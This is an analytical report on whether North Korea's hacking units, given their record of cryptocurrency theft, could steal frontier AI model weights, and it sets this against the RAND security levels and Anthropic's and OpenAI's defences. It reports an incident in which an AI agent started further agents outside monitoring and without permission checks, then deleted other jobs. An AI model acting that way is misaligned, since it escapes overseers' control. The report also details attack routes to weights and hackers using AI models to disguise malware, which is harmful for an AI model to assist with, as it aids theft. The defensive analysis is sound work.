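# North Korea's record of digital theft as evidence that it could steal AI model weights

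## The hackers, their thefts and the question to be judged

North Korea runs state hacking units that steal secrets and money. They have stolen more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Nearly half of that came from the exchange Binance in October 2026.

The same hackers might also try to steal AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the best level available, keep their weights secret. A country that can rob the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange seems, at first sight, able to copy a file from an AI company. The strength of that inference depends on what the robberies required and how much of that a theft of weights would also require.

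### The units and their names

Most of the hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), a joint study by the security firms Kudelski Security and Sekoia, traces the bureau to 2009, when the regime merged several older intelligence agencies into one that answers directly to the country's leader. In 2026 the regime renamed it the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau. Its hackers began with espionage and sabotage. From about 2014, the study says, bank robbery, ransomware and then cryptocurrency theft became a main source of revenue for the heavily sanctioned country.

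The loose public name for much of this activity is the Lazarus Group. MITRE's *Lazarus Group*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, attributes it to the bureau and dates its activity to at least 2009. Five names matter most for what follows, not all of them part of Lazarus:

- TraderTraitor robs exchanges and other firms that hold cryptocurrency. The name is the FBI's. Other trackers call the unit Jade Sleet, UNC4899 or Slow Pisces, according to Candid.Technology.
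- UNC1069 also steals cryptocurrency, and Inman and Hernandez (2026), in *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*, date its activity to at least 2018. Google now calls it MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. It was still breaking into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe late in 2026, as Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reported.
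- Andariel combines espionage with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
- Kimsuky collects intelligence. Its recent targets include Ukrainian experts on diplomacy and security, whom it approached with fake conference invitations, mostly without success, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war*.
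- The remote IT workers are thousands of trained software developers, stationed in China, Russia and elsewhere, who use American identities to get remote jobs at American and European companies, as Fortune (2026) describes. They send their salaries home, and some use their access to steal. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea’s Lazarus Operates Through Six Distinct Cyber Clusters* mentions a $62.5 million theft from a cryptocurrency project called Munchables.

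Sources use these names differently. Blockworks' *FBI flags imminent sale of $40M in stolen crypto funds* treats TraderTraitor as another name for the Lazarus Group and for APT38, an older label for the regime's financial thieves. The Japanese National Police Agency's alert, *Cyberattack by North Korean Cyber Actors, TraderTraitor*, treats TraderTraitor as one part of Lazarus. Clifford and colleagues divide Lazarus into six clusters and think APT38 has probably split in two, with Jade Sleet as one half.

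Some of this confusion arises because each security firm names what it sees in the networks it can watch, and no two firms watch the same ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), which introduced the NEPTUNE names for North Korean groups, says that exact matches between different firms' labels are therefore rarely possible. The rest comes from how the North Koreans operate. Their units often share people, malware and infrastructure, as MITRE notes, and CyberScoop describes operatives who move between hacking groups, freelance IT work and management. The regime also reorganises its agencies constantly. Clifford and colleagues read this as a deliberate way to keep rival agencies watching one another and to make it harder for foreign governments to know whom to sanction.

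Even the employer of the IT workers is unclear. Analysts at Google Cloud placed them under the ruling party in the years before the pandemic. But the administrative listings that CyberScoop describes show them working for an arm of the munitions ministry, the education department and the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

Because North Korea's hacking units share staff and tools, it is reasonable to treat a skill that one unit has shown as a skill the state has. But the agencies also compete for Kim Jong Un's favour, so outsiders cannot assume that TraderTraitor's best people would be lent to another unit's operation. This matters for AI weights because copying a secret file seems closer to Kimsuky's usual work than to TraderTraitor's, and the thefts that made North Korea's reputation were thefts of money. The difference between the units may be smaller than it looks, since Clifford and colleagues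 find that nearly all the clusters steal money, some of them probably to fund their own spying.

### Keys, wallets and the major thefts

A cryptocurrency balance is an entry on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A signing key, a short secret number, authorises transfers from that balance. Anyone who has the key, or can get the system that holds it to sign a transfer, can send the money, and no bank can reverse the payment.

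Exchanges divide their cryptocurrency between hot and cold wallets. A hot wallet's keys are kept on internet-connected computers so that customers can withdraw money at any hour. A cold wallet's keys are kept offline, which makes it slower to use but harder to rob. For large sums, an exchange may also require multi-signature approval, which means that several holders of separate keys must sign a transfer before it goes through.

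TRM Labs, another firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that the biggest losses of 2023 to 2025 came increasingly from compromised hot wallets, keys and signers and from takeovers of outside services, and less from flaws in the currencies' own code, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes one such case, in which an attacker submitted valid signed authorisations to one of the exchange's hot wallets. The attacker had obtained the means of signing without breaking the cryptography.

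The table lists the major thefts from 2016 to 2026. Most of the attributions come from police agencies, victims and tracing firms. Fortune (2023) reported that US officials had identified the hackers who stole from Ronin, a blockchain built for an online game. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, gives the FBI's attributions for Bybit, KelpDAO and Binance. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korean Hacking Groups Claimed Over 75% of All Crypto Hack Value* (2026) gives the dates of the two thefts in April 2026. Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, is the only victim listed that lost ordinary money.

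| Date | Victim | Sum | Who attributes it to North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Bangladesh Bank | $101 million | Clifford and colleagues, among others |
| 2022 | Ronin Network | $625 million | US officials |
| 2024 | DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange | 48.2 billion yen (about $308 million) | Japanese police, the FBI and the US Defense Department's cyber crime centre |
| 2025 | Bybit, an exchange in Dubai | $1.4–1.5 billion | FBI |
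| 1 April 2026 | Drift, a trading platform | about $290 million | TRM Labs |
| 18 April 2026 | KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service | nearly $300 million | FBI, TRM Labs |
| September 2026 | Bitget, an exchange | more than $387 million | Bitget, TRM Labs |
| 29 October 2026 | Binance, the largest exchange | $6.3–6.4 billion | FBI, US Secret Service, Binance, Chainalysis, TRM Labs |

The most often repeated totals come from Chainalysis, as reported by Greig. Suspected North Korean hacks account for more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026, and for almost 90% of all losses to cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. The average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, puts the North Korean total at $13.24 billion of the $22.34 billion stolen by all hackers, and North Korea's share of the losses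 in 2021 at 15%.

Chainalysis's count almost certainly includes the Binance theft, although press reports left this unclear. The count closed on 29 October, the day of the theft. Chainalysis had put North Korea's thefts at $660.5 million for 2023 and $1.34 billion for 2024 (The Record), and at about $2 billion for 2025 (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*). These total about $4 billion. The other large thefts of 2026 add roughly $1 billion. If the count excluded Binance, about $8 billion of it would have to come from 2021 and 2022, but cryptocurrency thieves worldwide took less than $4 billion in 2022.

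One robbery dominates the statistics, including the average. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the 2026 total at $7.4 billion. At $185 million per attack, that would mean about 40 attacks. Without the Binance theft, the other 39 average around $27 million, which is below the 2021 figure and close to the average for 2024, when Chainalysis counted 47 incidents. This calculation is rough because it mixes two firms' counts, but it is hard to find a steady rise in the typical haul. There are many modest thefts and a few enormous ones, and five thefts account for $9.1 billion of TRM Labs' $12.8 billion total. Because a thief needs to copy a model only once, the enormous thefts are the better guide for anyone guarding a single very valuable target.

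The two firms' totals also differ. TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion stolen in 100 incidents since 2017, which is less than Chainalysis counts over a shorter period. The firms must disagree about which thefts were North Korea's, what the stolen coins were worth, or both. Both totals are estimates, not audited losses like those a bank would report.

### How investigators attribute a theft

Investigators tie a theft to North Korea mainly by tracing the stolen money and comparing methods. Tracing is unusually easy with cryptocurrency because the ledger is public. Chainalysis named TraderTraitor about eight hours after money began to leave Binance, based on blockchain activity alone. The stolen funds had mixed with funds from the Bitget theft, which investigators had already attributed to North Korea. According to 品傳媒's summary of the findings, the funds moved in thousands of rapid, apparently automated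 transactions and kept returning to addresses the thieves had used before.

Evidence about methods comes from inside the victim's network. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance's own inquiry found fake recruitment interviews and malicious downloads like those in dozens of earlier North Korean operations. Governments may also have intelligence that outsiders cannot assess. *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (Yonhap, 2026) quotes an FBI alert that states without qualification that North Korea "was responsible".

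The money trail has a weak point. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told The Record that TraderTraitor hands its takings to Chinese money launderers almost at once, so the people seen moving the coins are the launderers rather than the North Koreans. If that is right, the mixing of Binance and Bitget funds proves that the two thefts shared a launderer but only suggests that the same thieves committed both. The attribution is still strong, because it also rests on the thieves' methods and because the victim, two tracing firms and two US agencies all reached it. Their conclusions are not fully independent, though, since they worked together on freezing the funds.

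North Korea denies the theft. *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that on 2 November Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister and a senior party official, called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation". According to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026), she accused Washington of trying to denigrate her country as a "cyber criminal state". North Korea has denied most earlier attacks linked to it, so this denial adds little information. President Trump expressed doubt about who was responsible, although the FBI had already named North Korea. Asked about the case at a Halloween party, he said "We don't know if it's North Korea", and added that investigators might still conclude that it was.

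If the doubters were right about Binance, the total stolen since 2021 would fall by almost half, and the evidence would no longer include a detailed and recent account of an intrusion. The thefts from Bybit, KelpDAO and DMM Bitcoin would remain, and the FBI has separately attributed each of them to North Korea.

### Four claims in one

To steal a frontier model's weights, North Korean hackers would have to enter the developer's network, reach the weights, copy them out before anyone stopped them, and then make use of them. They would have to succeed at all four steps, so a group with an even chance at each would complete one attempt in sixteen on average. A group that can keep trying after it fails has a better chance of succeeding eventually, and the North Koreans do keep trying. Binance says it stopped 57 of their attempts in 2026, a year in which another attempt succeeded.

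An intruder enters a network by getting control of a machine or account inside it, often by deceiving an employee. Another route is a supply-chain attack, in which the intruder tampers with software or a service that the victim trusts and reaches the victim through it. AI developers recruit engineers and install other people's code much as cryptocurrency exchanges do, so this is the stage at which stealing model weights most resembles stealing cryptocurrency.

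An intruder who controls an engineer's laptop must still reach the weights, usually by using the access of people who already have it. One way is to steal a session token, a temporary credential that a service issues after login. A thief who copies it can act as the user without passing the login check again. The final target at an exchange is whatever signs transfers, while at an AI developer it is the storage that holds the weights or the machines that run them. Experience with exchanges may be a poor guide to either.

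The thief then has to exfiltrate the weights, which means moving them out of the victim's network to a place the attacker controls. A cryptocurrency theft requires very little exfiltration. A typical signing key is 32 bytes long, and for the first transfers at Binance the hackers did not have to take a key at all, because they used the company's own signing service to move money on a public ledger. Weights have to be copied out as data, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, about thirty billion times the size of a key. Most of the Binance money was gone in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs, and a blockchain transfer is final once it goes through. A developer that notices its weights being copied can still cut the connection before the copy is complete.

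The hackers' last step is to use what they have stolen. They have to move stolen cryptocurrency through launderers before they can spend it, while to use stolen weights they would need computers that can run them and people who know how.

This report compares each skill in North Korea's record with the matching stage of a theft of model weights and reaches one of four verdicts. The skill carries over if the hackers have used it successfully against a similar obstacle. It carries over in part if the obstacle was easier, or if they have shown only some of what the stage requires. It is untested if no published operation called for it. It does not carry over if it worked only because of something peculiar to money, such as a ledger that accepts any valid signature. The lack of a public example is weak evidence that the hackers could not do something, because people who rob exchanges have had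 little reason to, for instance, move a terabyte out of a guarded network unseen.

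## What a thief must get past at a defended AI developer

A company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights on running, networked machines, so there are many copies in several kinds of place. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five settings that need protection. This study by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, introduced the security levels people now use to discuss the theft of weights.

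The first copies of the weights appear in the training cluster, where thousands of linked chips hold them in memory, adjust them, and regularly save a version to storage. Researchers then work with finished models, for example by training them further on a narrow task. The company's staff use the model for everyday work, and customers reach it through inference servers, which run the finished model and return its answers over the internet. Sometimes a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

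Some of these machines belong to other companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, as well as Anthropic's own, among the places customers can use its main models. It also lists special versions for US national security work in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The list does not show where every copy is stored, but a classified cloud presumably has to hold its own copy.

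### Who and what can read the weights

Millions of people use frontier models, but almost none of them can read the weights. A customer sends text to a server, which runs the model and returns only the answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from April 2026 in which contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The key let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, but they took no weights.

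The programs that train and run the model read the weights, so anyone who controls those programs, the accounts they run under or the machines themselves can read them too. This includes some of the developer's engineers and, in a rented data centre, possibly some of the owner's staff.

Encryption protects the weights only in part. A thief who steals a disk of encrypted weights cannot use them without the key, but ordinary chips can calculate only with decrypted numbers, so the weights are unencrypted in memory whenever the model runs.

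Weights are still easier to guard than know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that the methods behind a model sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of them away. Weights are a single digital object, and few jobs require having a copy. According to RAND, most uses of a model do not need free access to the full weights, so a developer can route them through an interface that makes copying difficult.

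### Thirty-eight methods and five levels of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. From these interviews and the published literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a method that would bring a thief closer to the weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets. For the rest, the researchers relied on the experts' judgement.

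| Category | Number of methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker has not yet found or fixed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving an employee into giving up access |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login system itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy |
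| AI-specific methods | 5 | Sending the model an input that makes its server run the attacker's code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in a data centre |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with outside code that the developer builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting an agent hired |

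North Korea's publicly reported operations mostly involve stolen credentials, malicious code, supply-chain attacks and people placed in jobs. Defenders should take little comfort from the kinds of attack missing from this list. RAND stresses that different kinds of attack often provide separate routes to the weights, and that strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. A developer with excellent guards at its data centres but poor checks on job applicants is especially vulnerable to North Korea.

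The study also sorts attacks into five levels by the resources behind them. Level one covers amateurs. Level two covers professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort, and level three covers crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Level four covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and the top cyber powers can run more than 100 of these a year. Level five covers the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. North Korea's units fit best at level four by these definitions.

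For each method, the experts rated an attacker's chance of success at each level from 1 to 5. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences, so the scores are a poor guide to how a frontier developer would fare, but they are more useful for comparing attackers. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for attackers below level four, and a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

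The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about states. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, because most advanced operations stay hidden for years and, according to many of the national security experts, the great majority of the most serious ones never become public. North Korea's thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges are an exception, because the losses appear on a public ledger within minutes. This is one reason its thefts are much better known than its spying.

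### What each security level adds

RAND matched the five levels of attacker with five levels of defence, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. From SL3 upward, RAND also asks for multiple independent layers of defence, so that the failure of one does not expose the weights.

| Level | Attackers it aims to stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
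| SL1 | Amateurs | Login checks beyond a password, records of who opened what | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, physical login keys, a watch on all copies, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, fewer authorised people, approval by more than one person, interfaces that hinder copying | 2 |
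| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, encrypted computation | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access | 8 |

Suppose a thief has taken over an engineer's laptop, which is roughly where many North Korean operations against exchanges begin. At SL1, the laptop might hold a copy of the weights. SL2 rules that out, but the engineer's account may still be able to open the weights on a server, in which case the thief can too.

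SL3 is the first level at which controlling one employee should not be enough to steal the weights. Engineers work through an interface that can run or test the model without handing over the file, and a colleague has to approve any further access. The thief must deceive or compromise a second person, or find a flaw in the interface. RAND also recommends that the interface contain as little code as possible, since each extra feature could introduce a flaw. Decoys, such as a fake file that no honest employee has a reason to open, give the defenders a chance to notice someone looking around.

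SL4 is designed for an attacker who can defeat ordinary software, so its most important restrictions are built into hardware, where an intruder with administrator rights cannot simply switch them off. It also includes confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Done properly, this would keep weights secret even from the people who run the data centre. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use.

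At RAND's SL5, a compromised laptop would not give a thief access to the stored weights, because no network connects the two. The thief would have to get someone into a guarded room, under supervision, and then get a large amount of data out. RAND makes an exception for copies of the model that serve customers, because these have to be reachable from outside. Protecting them to the same standard would take special hardware that did not yet exist. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to get there.

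The experts disagreed about how well the higher security levels would work. Some thought SL3's controls would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also thought weights could not be secure unless developers drastically cut the number of people authorised to access them, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Proposing it would make little sense if developers already limited access to a few dozen people, so the actual numbers in 2024 were probably much higher. Limits on how fast data can leave the system were just as controversial.

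### What Anthropic claims, and whom it does not claim to stop

Anthropic has published more detail than OpenAI about how it protects weights. It calls its current standard ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and adopted it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out. The February 2026 report lists ten security controls. Several of them bear directly on methods that North Korean hackers use:

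- A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights.
- Employees' devices run only software that the company has approved in advance.
- Staff log in with physical keys that work only on the genuine site, so a fake login page gains a thief nothing.
- Privileged accounts in the cloud have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems refuse commands from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

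The last of these controls should make a stolen session token useless on a hacker's own computer, but it would do less against a hacker who operates through the employee's machine. The other five controls cover approved devices, limits on where weights can be stored, separation between networks, central monitoring and a cap on how fast data can leave.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to go further by ending permanent high-level access to weights, giving researchers tools that never access the weights directly, and planting fake weights as decoys. The 2026 list doesn't mention decoys, but this is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped them, since a company has good reason not to advertise them.

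Anthropic's ASL-3 standard aims to protect model weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Anthropic therefore does not claim it could stop a North Korean operation aimed at Claude's weights. The thieves would still have to get past the ASL-3 controls, which might stop them.

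ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it adopted ASL-3. Before then, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The exclusion matters here because North Korea's IT workers try to become insiders and its hackers take over insiders' accounts. It also makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, which aims to stop insiders as well as criminals.

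*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report, says that state attackers with new chains of zero-days were still out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop them. It expected the problem to grow because new data centres come online with uneven security, attackers are getting better AI tools, and the incentive to steal weights rises as developers close off other ways of exploiting their models.

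The August report also described a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents without permission checks, also outside the monitoring. Anthropic found out only by accident, when one of them deleted many other jobs. Nobody stole anything, and ai.rud.is reports new controls that would very likely have blocked agents from being started this way. But the monitoring still did not cover every employee or all activity on such clusters, and a patient intruder looks for gaps of this kind.

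Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models pass certain thresholds, such as the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. The company does not promise to reach that standard on its own, arguing that if only careful developers slowed down, the least careful ones would set the pace.

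Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how far off isolation is. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the restrictions would slow people down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Because it is now building its own data centres, it also set new goals for their physical security, with a target date of July 2027. Anthropic says in the roadmap that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

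### OpenAI's claims and the outside checks

OpenAI describes its defences in more general terms. It uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, which asks for adequate cybersecurity. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists controls from the framework, including encryption of weights in storage and in transit, login checks beyond a password and approval by several people. These overlap with RAND's SL1 to SL3, but a list of controls cannot establish which level a company meets, because that depends on how completely the company applies them.

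In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with a Critical level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved work on Astra and other cyber models to isolated test environments, with restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI took these measures after early signs of Astra's abilities and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

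Models like Astra also weaken an assumption behind RAND's levels, which is that a large supply of zero-days is the mark of a well-funded state, as it was in 2024. If attackers can use a model that finds zero-days, groups that RAND would have placed at level three or four may be able to do some of what it expected only from higher levels. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain. Still, a developer that reached a security level as defined in 2024 may not be able to stop the same groups today.

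Outside checks on these defences are limited. According to Blockport, OpenAI's controls align with several ISO standards and with SOC 2, an auditing scheme for companies that handle other people's data. Anthropic has also tried to align its programme with similar standards. Auditors who apply them check whether a company has sensible controls and follows them, which falls short of testing whether a state's hackers could get through.

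A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The exercise tested the monitoring of AI models, not the storage of weights. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also order an outside review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the trust did not order one for the August report and should at least do so for the next.

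### An exchange beside a developer

Any customer with a balance can have an exchange send money to a stranger, and software approves most of these withdrawals without human review. The signing service therefore has to accept requests from other systems. A thief who controls one of those systems, or the signing service itself, can send requests that look like ordinary withdrawals. Cold wallets have stricter controls, but only a few people hold their keys, and a thief can try to identify them.

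| | Typical exchange | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What a customer can set off | A payment from the hot wallet | An answer from the model |
| What can release the asset | The signing service and the systems it trusts, or a few holders of cold-wallet keys | Programs that read weights, the engineers who manage them, possibly staff at partner clouds |
| Does the asset normally go to strangers? | Yes, constantly | No |
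| Can most of it stay offline? | Yes, in cold wallets | Not while customers are using the model |

The developer has the advantage over an exchange in the third row. No customer should ever receive the weights, and the developer knows in advance which new data centres and partners' clouds they will be sent to, so it can raise an alarm when a copy leaves for any other destination. An exchange routinely sends genuine payments to addresses it has never seen, and has to pick out the fraudulent payment among them.

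The exchange has the advantage in the fourth. It can keep most of its money offline, which limits the loss from a break-in. A developer can store old or unreleased models offline, but each server or group of servers that runs the current model has to hold all of it, so a thief who copies the weights from any one of them has the whole model. More machines can probably read a popular model's weights than can sign for an exchange's cold wallet. More people may be able to as well, though SL3's interfaces and approvals are meant to prevent that.

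Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can put a number on the chance that a theft of their weights would succeed, because the companies have not published how many people can read the weights, how many copies exist or how many employees of cloud providers could reach them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic removed the caveats on six of its ten controls from the public version of the August report and did not identify the six. That is a reasonable precaution against thieves, but it leaves outsiders knowing more about which defences exist than about where they are weak.

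It is also unclear how often anyone has tried to steal model weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked and could not be recalled, citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral. Those leaks became known because the models appeared in public. A state that copied weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know about it.

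## Getting in through employees and job applicants

North Korea gets into companies by tricking their engineers and by getting its own people hired. In the first scheme, a hacker poses as a recruiter or business contact and persuades an engineer to open a file, complete a coding test or join a rigged video call, any of which can infect the engineer's computer. Engineers who want a new job will often run code that a stranger sends them. In the second scheme, a North Korean gets a remote job under a false identity and logs in as an employee, using a laptop and password that the company provides.

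### False recruiters and rigged calls

The theft from Ronin, the blockchain behind Sky Mavis's game Axie Infinity, in March 2022 probably began with a job offer. According to The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world’s most popular crypto*, people claiming to represent a company that did not exist encouraged Sky Mavis staff to apply for jobs there, partly through LinkedIn. A senior engineer applied, went through several rounds of interviews and received a very generous offer in a PDF that contained spyware.

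The hackers still needed signatures from five of the nine computers, called validators, that approved withdrawals from Ronin. Sky Mavis ran four of them, which the hackers reached through the compromised employee. According to *Back to Building*, the company's own account, they got the fifth through an old permission. In November 2021, when the game had more users than its systems could handle, a group called the Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the hackers used it to get the signature of the group's validator. They took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a dollar-linked coin. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and noticed six days later. The Block values the loss at $540 million and others at $625 million, probably because the price of ether rose during those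 six days.

The job-offer story rests on two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the case. Sky Mavis has confirmed only that a phishing attack compromised one employee, who has since left. The account of the validators is better documented and matters more to anyone guarding weights. The requirement for five approvals out of nine was weaker than it sounds, because one company held four and could still obtain the fifth. A rule that a second employee must approve access to weights would fail in the same way if a thief could obtain both approvals through one compromised account.

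Hackers can also trick employees without offering them a job. Inman and Hernandez of Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigated an intrusion by UNC1069 at a financial technology company. The hackers had taken over a cryptocurrency executive's Telegram account and used it to message the victim. They then sent a link to book a half-hour meeting, which led to a fake Zoom page on their own server. The victim remembered seeing a video of another company's chief executive that looked like a deepfake, though Mandiant found no forensic evidence to confirm this. The call seemed to have a sound problem, and the page listed commands that would supposedly fix it. The victim ran them, and one of them began the infection.

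Mandiant found seven families of malware on that computer, an unusually large number for a single victim. The malware collected saved passwords, browser data, Telegram data and notes, and could record what the victim typed. It also copied browser cookies, which often contain session tokens. Mandiant thinks the hackers wanted to steal cryptocurrency and to use the victim's identity to deceive others, as they had used the executive's.

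The computer had no endpoint detection software, which watches a machine for suspicious behaviour, and Apple's built-in system recorded some of what the malware did without blocking it. A frontier developer's laptops should be much harder to infect, but attackers could start with the victim's personal computer. UNC1069 and related groups have previously moved from people's personal computers to their company ones.

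### Infecting developers by the thousand

The operations against Ronin and the financial technology company required patience and a carefully chosen victim. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a cruder group that targets people in bulk. Expel, the security firm that published the study, calls the group HexagonalRodent and suspects that its members may have started out as fraudulent IT workers. They approach cryptocurrency developers on LinkedIn or advertise jobs on recruitment sites, then send applicants a coding test to complete at home. The test contains malware that can start as soon as the developer opens the project. If it doesn't, running the code starts other malware hidden in it.

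The group uses AI for much of its work. Its members used ChatGPT and the AI coding tool Cursor. They built websites for fake companies with AI, illustrated the staff profiles with generated faces, and registered one of the companies in Mexico. They also used AI to write two of their newer hacking tools, which Expel could confirm because the hackers accidentally leaked some of their prompts. In several of these prompts, the hackers asked American models to check the coding tests for malware. Job applicants had been running the same check, easily finding the malware and publicly exposing the recruiters, so the hackers were probably trying to produce tests that a model would judge safe.

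Expel obtained the group's performance records from a misconfigured server. They listed 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 infected computers belonging to developers. The records also contained 31 campaign numbers, divided among six teams. If each number belongs to one person, the average operator infected almost 90 computers.

The wallets that the group logged in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million. The group may have stolen less than that, because separate security devices protected many of the wallets, and Expel could not tell which ones the hackers had emptied. Expel traced money from at least 13 of the wallets to a known North Korean address.

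HexagonalRodent is good at infecting developers' computers, but Expel saw no sign that it tried to move from them into employers' networks. It mostly stole cryptocurrency wallets and passwords. On its own, such a group is a minor threat to model weights, but it could infect an AI company engineer's computer by chance and pass the credentials to a more capable unit. Expel reports no such handover, though North Korean units share tools and staff.

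A few of the developers opened the test on work computers. Their employers had leading endpoint detection products, but these raised no alerts until their makers added rules for the addresses of the hackers' servers. Hutchins thinks the malware escaped notice because the hackers wrote it in JavaScript and Python, which many of the victims used at work, so it looked like ordinary programming. This matters for AI developers because most AI research code is in Python.

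North Korean operatives have also targeted people who want to work in AI. Lyngaas, a CNN reporter, described a fake job-application site that the security firm Validin discovered in 2025. It was aimed at applicants to major American AI and cryptocurrency companies, and one listing was for a Claude-related role at Anthropic. The operatives wanted lasting access to applicants' computers before the applicants started their new jobs. Many applicants presumably already worked at other technology companies. The FBI's (2024) list of warning signs includes a request to run code on a computer that belongs to the applicant's current employer.

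### The remote worker and the laptop farm

A North Korean who wants to be hired needs an identity, a face to show in the interview and an address. According to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which eleven countries issued together, the workers forge documents or use someone else's, and they increasingly pay other people to attend interviews, sometimes in person.

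After hiring the worker, the employer ships a laptop to an address in the United States. A paid helper there keeps it running, often beside dozens of others, in what investigators call a laptop farm. The helper connects it to a device that relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet. The worker can then operate the laptop from, for example, China, while the employer sees an approved computer logging in from an American home.

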